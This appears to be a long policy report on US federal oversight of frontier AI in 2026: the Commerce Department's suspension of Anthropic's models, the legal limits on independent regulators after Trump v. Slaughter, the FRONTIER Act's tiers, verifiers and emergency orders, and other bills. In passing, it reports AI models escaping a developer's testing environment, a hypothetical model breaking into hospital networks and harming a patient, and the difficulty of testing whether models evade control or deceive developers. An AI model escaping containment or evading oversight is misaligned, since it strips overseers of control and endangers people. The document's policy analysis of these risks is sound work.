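On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The think tank concluded that the two episodes amounted to licensing in practice, because every developer now knew what the government might do to a company that displeased it.

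Writers on the right reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

This seems to describe the pressure on companies accurately. The Center for American Progress is less clearly right in suggesting that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to cooperate. The framework did not exist until August, so Anthropic could not have declined to join it in June. The four representatives were trying to find out, among other things, whether the company had turned down some earlier request.

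With a licensing system, companies would at least know whom to ask for permission to release a model. In August, a group of senators asked for the names of the officials who decide on model releases. Their letter, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), lists seven bodies that might have a role, including CAISI, the NSA and the National Security Council. In October, the president added another, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

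The administration still prefers to avoid regulation. On September 29 it unveiled an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor this.

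### Khanna's argument for independence

Khanna said that decisions like these looked political. He proposed an independent body on the model of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines and wholesale electricity. His argument has three premises:

1. Decisions about whether a model is safe to release need public trust.
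2. An agency under the president's direction will not have that trust.
3. An independent commission would.

Trust matters more for AI models than for many other products because outsiders can rarely check a decision to withdraw a model. The evidence may be classified or, like a working jailbreak, too dangerous to publish, so people have to judge the officials instead. A decision can be correct even if people distrust the officials who made it. The Center for American Progress, which is harshly critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But if half the country assumes that the next withdrawal is a political favor, companies will find it easier to resist, even if the withdrawal is urgently needed.

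A good deal of evidence supports the second premise. Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department then dropped Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. When the department acted against Anthropic's models in June, a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected retaliation and doubted that officials were seriously afraid of the model.

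Some evidence points the other way. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, though OpenAI was not in a comparable feud with the administration. And the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks, which would be short for a punishment. Officials may well have been worried about security. But they published neither the standard nor the findings, so outsiders could not have told an honest decision from a vindictive one. This part of Khanna's complaint does not depend on anyone's motives.

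Some people would reject the second premise on principle. They think an official whom the president can fire is more trustworthy because voters can punish the president for the official's mistakes, whereas they can't hold anyone accountable at the next election if an independent commissioner wrongly blocks a useful medical model. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the constitutional version of this view, that any president may remove people who exercise executive authority.

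In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would constrain whichever officials make the decision, while Khanna's proposal would give the decision to an independent commission. Congress could adopt either or both, but in 2026 the Supreme Court made Khanna's proposal much harder to carry out.

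### What legal independence consists of

An agency is legally independent to the extent that the president cannot dictate its decisions. Congress has usually tried to achieve this with the same few provisions. Commissioners serve fixed terms that end in different years, so a new president inherits most of them. They decide by majority vote, and the law often caps the number from one party. The president may remove a commissioner only for cause, which usually means "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The agency may also have its own income, such as fees on the companies it regulates.

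The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission each have five members who serve five-year terms, no more than three of whom can belong to the same party. Both agencies recover most of their costs from the industries they regulate, although Congress approves their budgets.

The other provisions depend on the limit on removal. A five-year term offers little protection if the president can end it at any time, and a cap of three members per party does not guarantee that the other party has any. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also has such a cap. In March 2025 President Trump fired both of its Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and Slaughter sued.

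### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court decided her case on June 29, 2026, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It ruled 6–3 that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violated the separation of powers. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. The 1935 Court had upheld limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners on the theory that the commission did not exercise executive power. Roberts called this an "almost fictional view" of the FTC, according to HR Dive. He reasoned that the commission exercises executive power because it enforces laws, and that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise that power on his behalf.

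The law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* summarizes the Supreme Court's holding as covering the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can now fire the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. An AI commission that licensed auditors, fined developers or halted models would exercise executive power much as the FTC does, so its members probably could not be protected from being fired at will.

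| Feature | Can Congress still give it to an AI regulator? |
|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Yes, but the president can end a term early |
| A board that decides by majority | Yes |
| A cap on members from one party | Probably, but it cannot keep the other party's members in their seats |
| Removal only for cause | Not if the agency exercises executive power |
| Funding outside the annual budget | Yes, within limits; the Court upheld such funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024 |

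The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, preserving its independence in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. An AI commission probably could not claim the same treatment. In a 2025 order, the Court had described the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first national banks, and a new licensing body would lack that structure and history.

Congress might still be able to shield a body that has no power over companies from presidential control. An institute that only tested models and published its findings would bind nobody, so it might fall outside the ruling, though courts would have to decide that. Congress could also put the institute in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot fire. But in 1986 the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out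 the laws. A body independent of the president therefore could not stop a dangerous model and could probably only warn people about it, whereas Khanna's proposal needs both independence and power over companies.

### What a commission could do without protection from removal

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission in 2028, and a company whose founder has insulted the president wants to release a new model. The commission's staff find no serious danger, and the members vote 3–2 to allow the release. The president fires two of the three members who voted to allow it, and the next day the remaining members vote 2–1 to block it.

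Before 2026 the two fired members could have sued for their jobs and probably won, but after *Slaughter* they would lose. The company might still win if the law requires the commission to publish its evidence and reasons, because it could then show a judge that the new decision contradicts the staff's findings. Courts can overturn agency decisions that have no reasonable basis. The firings would also be public, and the president would need the Senate's consent to fill the seats permanently.

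The June 2026 action had few such safeguards. The department published no findings, and the export statute largely exempts its decisions from ordinary court review. The Center for American Progress therefore wants any power to restrict models to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. An override would be weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can reverse executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Disclosure and judicial review look more useful, and neither depends on who can fire the commissioners.

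### Would an AI regulator do what the nuclear regulator did?

Khanna's choice of the NRC is open to objection because many people blame the agency for stifling the nuclear industry. It approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Critics argue that long reviews and changing safety requirements made reactors so expensive that utilities gave up on them, and the country burned more coal instead. On this view, a regulator that gets blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits will keep demanding more safety, no matter what benefits are lost. An AI commission would have the same incentive, and the losses could include new medicines.

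Regulation probably raised the cost of nuclear power, but it is difficult to say how much of the industry's decline it explains. Utilities were already canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then turned much of the public against nuclear power, so a lack of safety also badly harmed the industry. When the NRC finally approved two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, they took more than a decade to complete and cost about twice the original budget, largely because of construction problems.

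Congress can also write a better mandate. In 2024, it directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. It could give an AI commission a similar instruction from the start and set a deadline after which a developer may proceed with a model unless the commission objects.

Slow reviews are a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. A three-year review is short compared with the 60 years a reactor may run, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Reviews of models could be far shorter, though. The executive order provides for up to 30 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch. A similar limit would avoid the worst delays of nuclear licensing, provided that the commission could not keep restarting the review period.

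The comparison has another weakness. The NRC can set a standard and check a reactor design against it because engineers can calculate how the core behaves when a pump fails. Nobody can yet calculate in the same way whether a model will try to evade its developer's control, so an AI commission would have to rely on tests that may miss the problem. Its decisions could look arbitrary even if its members were free of political pressure.

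Some of the NRC's history supports Khanna. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. CAISI has similarly mixed duties. It looks for dangers in companies' models, serves as the industry's main contact in government and represents the country against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. Separating these tasks would not require a commission whose members are protected from removal, so *Slaughter* does not prevent it.

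But the NRC is no longer a reliable example of an independent agency. In 2025, executive orders gave the White House budget office oversight of its rulemaking and required faster licensing, according to AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*. The orders also asked the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation exposure limits. President Trump fired an NRC commissioner that June without giving a cause.

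### Capture and delay

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This seems a serious risk for AI. A handful of developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models and pay them far more than the government does. A commission would have to hire from these developers, and its staff might hope to return to them. If fees from five companies funded the commission, it would also have a financial reason to keep all five in business.

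But the present arrangements are vulnerable to capture too. A company that wants a favor from a commission has to persuade three members, while now it may need to persuade only one official or the president. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could delay one company's model and readily approve a competitor's in which his family has invested. Congress could reduce the risk of capture at a commission by barring staff from joining a developer for some years after they leave and by requiring the commission to publish its test results, so that outside researchers could spot a lenient decision.

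One plan inside the administration would have given the industry a larger role in oversight. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Such a body could pay salaries closer to the industry's and would probably act faster than a government agency. But it would also be easier for the industry to capture, and it might still be under presidential control, because the president can now fire the SEC's commissioners.

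The other common complaint is that commissions are slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year, and a board also has to meet and vote. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department was able to act just by sending a letter. If a model were breaking into hospital networks, a response that had to go through the full rulemaking process would come far too late.

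Acting quickly had a drawback in that case, because an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer. Congress could give a commission a similar emergency power with limits. For example, the chair could be allowed to suspend a model immediately for 14 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless the full board renewed it and published its reasons. Under that rule, the June suspension would have come up for renewal on June 26, four days before Lutnick withdrew it.

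## The FRONTIER Act: a supervisor of frontier developers inside the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) is the most developed proposal in the House. It would create a supervisor of frontier developers inside the Commerce Department and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, subject to time limits and court review. Its sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and his main partner is Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The supervisor would answer to the Commerce Secretary, so it would not have the independence from the president that Representative Khanna wants.

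### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on June 4, 2026. Besides frontier models, it covered teacher training, layoffs, cybersecurity, research and the impersonation of federal officials. The draft relied on CAISI for oversight and would have written the center into law under a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary. It provided $300 million for the center over three years, according to Gizmodo. That is $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

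On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The act does not mention CAISI. The division of work among House committees may explain this, since the Science Committee was already handling the center.

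| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | More than $50 million in revenue the year before | Any company that trains a frontier model |
| Must a catastrophe happen in a single incident? | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Federal supervisor | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money authorized for the supervisor | $100 million a year for three years | None |
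| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Power to suspend a model | No | Yes |

The July bill came out in the same week as the news of OpenAI's escaped models. In announcing it, Lori Trahan's office cited a system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". In August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Trahan proposed revisions on November 19. If Congress does not enact the bill by early January 2027, it expires with the current Congress and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

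### Three sizes of developer

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. A company must meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below.

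| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, summaries of internal risks, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

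The June draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no customers train frontier models without any obligations. The July bill closes only part of that gap. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework, hire an auditor or register. It would have to provide a transparency report only when it released a model to others. Until then, the government might not know what the laboratory was building unless something went wrong.

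The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### What developers would have to do

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help someone make or release.

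The bill differs more from the state laws in what developers must report. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The rest of the definition matches California's. OpenAI probably would have had to report the Hugging Face hack under this bill. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer that shut a model down within minutes might argue that it never lost control.

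The deadlines are less of an improvement, because both would fall after the injury in the example of the model that broke into a hospital's network. Engineers discovered the escape at hour 8 and learned at hour 24 that a patient had received a harmful dose. The 72-hour rule would require a report to the under secretary by hour 80. If the engineers realized at hour 8 that patients were in imminent danger, a separate 24-hour rule would give them until hour 32 to tell a law enforcement agency.

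As in the three states, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation and review them every year. The rules might require every framework to include a test, before each release, of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Their strictness would depend almost entirely on who is under secretary.

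The yearly audit closely resembles the Illinois one and checks whether the company has followed its framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license.

### Licensed verifiers and the test they apply

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the under secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which is a harder question than the one the auditor answers. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so that the developer could not soften it first.

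To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan with its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its license if it lost that independence or if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

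Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose one IVO estimates that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, and that its medical research will probably save 2,000 lives. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model passes. If a second IVO puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is 10,000 lives and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions without either making an obvious mistake.

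The test also allows a useful model to pose more risk than a useless one. Societies treat cars and medicines the same way, but the people exposed to a pandemic may not benefit from the model.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, against a frontier developer of any size. The procedure would be as follows:

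1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that training, releasing or internally using the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which binds the developer as soon as it receives the order and lasts up to 45 days. Congress gets a copy within three days.
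4. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer.
5. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. There is no limit on renewals of up to 90 days each, but each needs a new finding based on current facts.
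6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer has a constitutional claim. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it without a judge considering it. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not have seen the reasons. Anthropic and Congress would have seen them, which is still more than the export rules required.

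The bill tries to prevent a repeat of June by making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the limit depends on the reason for the restriction, so an official who cited another ground, such as foreign military use, could argue that it did not apply and use export law again. A court would then have to decide what the government's real reason was.

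The bill also defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of disaster. A Secretary could therefore argue that any such chance existing today is "present". A narrower definition would protect companies better and make the power harder to abuse.

The early warning system is much narrower than the power it supports. Only IVOs have a duty to refer a danger to the Secretary, and only very large developers must hire an IVO. If a smaller company reports an escaped model, the under secretary must review the report but has no duty to pass it on to the Secretary.

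### An example: Fernhill AI

Suppose the act is fully in effect and an invented company, Fernhill AI, has these figures:

| Year | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2027 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2028 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Total | $7 billion | $14 billion |

On January 1, 2029, Fernhill is a very large developer, because $7 billion exceeds $5 billion and $14 billion exceeds $10 billion. With revenue of $4.9 billion over the three years, it would have been merely large and would not have needed an IVO, whatever it spent. As things stand, it must:

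- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if one threatens death or serious injury;
- publish, follow and annually review a safety framework;
- undergo a compliance audit every year;
- send the under secretary a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
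- register every year, disclose its owners and pay a fee;
- retain an IVO, give it access and respond to its reports.

If Fernhill goes 30 days without publishing its framework, each day is a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum total is $30 million, or 0.75% of its 2028 revenue. Fernhill spends that much on AI in about a day and a half at its 2028 rate. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost $10 million a day, or $300 million in total, which is 7.5% of its 2028 revenue. Executives who willfully violated the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which might concern them more than the fine.

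These fines are much larger than the state ones, but they apply only to what the bill forbids. Suppose Fernhill's IVO reports on March 1 that the developer's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, though the danger isn't imminent. By March 15, Fernhill must tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. The IVO has until March 22 to give its opinion of that response. By March 31, Fernhill must send the under secretary a report that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the IVO's assessment.

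Fernhill could do all this on time without changing the model. The bill fines developers for failing to hire an IVO, cooperate with it or respond to it, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The under secretary could order another assessment and might be able to require corrections through the licensing regulations, though the bill is vague on this. Otherwise, the government would have to wait until the danger became imminent.

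### An office created in a definition

The July bill creates the supervisor's post, an under secretary appointed by the Secretary, in the 21st of its 22 definitions. The bill has no section establishing an office, authorizes no money and grants no special power to hire technical staff. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan, the under secretary would make the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license and oversee the IVOs.

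Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to finish rules on safety frameworks, on IVO licensing, and on which changes to a model or framework require new disclosures. Each rule would have to go through public comment, which often takes far longer than 180 days even at an established agency. Confidential channels for incident and risk reports would be due by the same deadline. The office would then have to review every report developers submitted.

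Developers' fees would pay for little of this, because the bill lets the under secretary charge large developers only for the cost of the registration system. New York will bill them for the cost of its office. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, along with power to pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. The July bill moved the work to a new official without the funding or the pay authority. The Commerce Department could still lend staff to the under secretary, and Congress could provide money in a later spending bill.

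The under secretary would also have few ways to investigate independently. The under secretary could demand an IVO's unredacted report and the evidence behind it, but the bill does not authorize the office to test a model, enter a company's premises or subpoena its messages. A large developer below the top tier has no IVO, so the under secretary would have to rely on the company's disclosures and its own auditor's reports.

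The method of appointment is unusual because the president nominates the Commerce Department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The provision is probably valid, since the Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint lower-ranking officers. It would fill the post faster, but the drawback is that the official who licenses every IVO could come and go as quickly as CAISI's recent leaders.

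### What the November revisions change

Trahan's November 19 revisions respond to several of these weaknesses. They would create an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head, and add corrective orders and assigned evaluators.

Senate confirmation would give senators a public hearing to ask whether the nominee understood frontier models and had ties to a developer. It would not stop the president from firing the head, especially after *Slaughter*, but it would make it harder to install a permanent replacement quietly. However, a Senate dispute could leave the post empty while deadlines passed.

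A formal office gives Congress something to fund, and its staff can outlast a particular under secretary, but creating the office does not fund it. Even the June draft only authorized $100 million a year, which Congress would have had to appropriate separately.

Corrective orders may be the most important addition. The July text lets the government demand paperwork or suspend a model in an emergency, but gives it very few powers in between. If an official could order Fernhill to fix its biological safeguards in March, they would not have to choose between accepting the company's refusal and declaring an imminent catastrophe. Officials could also misuse this power to harass a company, so the reasons they must give and the developer's right to appeal matter as much here as for emergency orders.

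Assigned evaluators address a problem with the July bill's market for IVOs, in which each developer chooses and pays its own verifier. With only a handful of very large developers, an IVO with two clients could lose half its income by displeasing one. Credit rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, the developer can't shop for a lenient one, though the evaluator might still hope for a job there later.

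### Who should test the models first?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to supply the independent checks at first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet and that one will take time to develop. Approved private firms could gradually take over once the market was healthy, but the government would always keep the power to act when they failed. ARI also argues that companies cannot be left to set the standards themselves, because each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

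ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* predicts that the market for IVOs will take years to set up, while the July bill would displace state laws immediately. The bill's schedule supports the prediction about timing. If Congress enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the under secretary licensed the first IVO six months later, very large developers would have until late February 2029 to hire one, because the bill gives them a year from the first license. The first assessment might not arrive until August 2029, almost two and a half years after enactment. If no qualified organization applied for a license, the duty to hire one would never begin.

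ARI's second objection would remain even if there were plenty of IVOs. The bill leaves the decision to release a high-risk model to its developer, which first weighs the benefits against the risks and also profits from the release. ARI credits the bill for letting the government halt a model after release. That is too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an emergency order binds the developer and those acting with it but can't retrieve copies from strangers.

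Obernolte argues that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and gives them clear rules while requiring independent evaluation. Supporters quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* argue specifically for IVOs. Andrew Freedman, who runs the IVO advocacy group Fathom, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, but that competing verifiers can update their tests without waiting for a new regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also values oversight that can change as fast as AI does. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, sees outside evaluation as a quick way to build expertise beyond the executive branch and to learn how companies use their models internally.

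The argument for expertise outside the executive branch is stronger since CAISI stopped publishing its research. If the government did all the testing, an administration could suppress a bad result for a favored company or exaggerate one for a company it disliked. The July bill would make findings harder to suppress, because an IVO's findings would go to the developer as well as the under secretary, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version.

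Freedman's claim that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes" is harder to accept. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly missed a model's ability to design a virus might lose its license, but it would not have to compensate anyone. The immunity helps attract firms, since few would take the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar judgment. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance might also attract firms, and would give them more to lose from a careless assessment.

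Some tests also need the government. Checking whether a model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon requires people who know the classified details, and an ordinary private firm cannot employ them without official help. Private evaluators may be as good as government ones, or better, at testing for cyberattack capabilities or loss of control.

ARI seems right about the first years, and supporters of IVOs have a reasonable case for later. Congress could have CAISI test very large developers' models until enough licensed IVOs are operating, while keeping the classified tests in government permanently. CAISI would then need a budget much closer to the $100 million a year in the June draft than to its current $10 million.

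## Other proposed federal bodies, from an evaluation program to a Department of AI

Besides the FRONTIER Act, members of Congress have proposed oversight bodies that range from a disclosure program at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to a cabinet department whose approval developers would need for advanced models. The proposals differ most in what the government could do about a dangerous model. Some would only let it require the developer to disclose information, while others would let it shut the model down.

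### Two early plans

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley of Missouri published a framework for an independent body that would license AI companies. Companies would have needed a license to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or systems for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could have audited the companies. The senators never introduced the whole framework as a bill.

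In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a developer would have had to run a government-designed test on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and send in the results. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days. If it found insufficient safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could have prohibited the model's release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

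The 2024 bill was weaker than a true licensing law. The office could choose not to review a model, and the bill did not itself require developers to wait out the 90 days, though the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. It also barred the office from requiring tests for any other risks, so the office could have studied loss of control but not made developers test for it. But the bill made more provision for staffing than the July text of the FRONTIER Act does, authorizing $50 million and letting the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal federal pay scale. It expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the bill was introduced.

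### Guidelines and disclosure

The mildest of the current proposals is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. According to Common Dreams, it would direct NIST to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely.

On September 24, 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed having the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The senators had already asked AI companies to improve their model and system cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model can do and how they tested it. In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, they called such reports "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models".

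The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a similar House bill from March 2026, would have the FTC decide what companies must disclose to consumers about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The required information would include the computing power used to train and run a model, according to Alston & Bird. A company that built a product on someone else's model, such as a companion chatbot, would have to link to the original disclosures.

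The House bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FTC's existing powers. Unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the FTC can demand documents from a company it is investigating, so it could check whether a disclosure was true. But a company that accurately disclosed a dangerous capability could still sell the model.

### An evaluation program in the Energy Department

Blumenthal and Hawley returned in September 2025 with a bill that has no licenses. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It would work as follows:

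1. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must take part. On request, it must give the department the model's code, training data, weights and other material.
2. The department tests the model, if necessary in classified facilities, for dangers that include loss of control and use as a weapon.
3. A developer that releases a model without meeting its duty to participate pays at least $1 million a day.
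4. Within about a year, the Secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program itself ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A developer has to take the test but does not have to pass it, so it could cooperate fully and still release a model that the department considered dangerous. The exception would be if another agency stepped in, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

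The program would still be a large improvement on CAISI's testing, because no company could decline to take part. The Energy Department is also a sensible place for some of the work. It runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it employs people who can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is dangerous, and it owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It has less experience with questions such as whether a model is deceiving its developer.

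In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill. They cited AI agents that had hacked public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee a year earlier, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was by then negotiating a different bill.

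### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a graduated set of orders:

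- reduce the model's capabilities;
- limit access to it;
- suspend its operation;
- shut it down completely.

The milder orders are useful because a full shutdown can itself cause harm. If hospitals or power companies rely on a model, officials may hesitate to shut it down, but they could still order the developer to block only the dangerous capability. The June action against Anthropic had no such intermediate option.

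Companies would have to build the means to carry out these orders before receiving any, report certain incidents to DHS, and preserve evidence, including the model's weights and records of its activity. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company just above that revenue threshold could owe as much for 25 days of defiance as it earns from those systems in a year.

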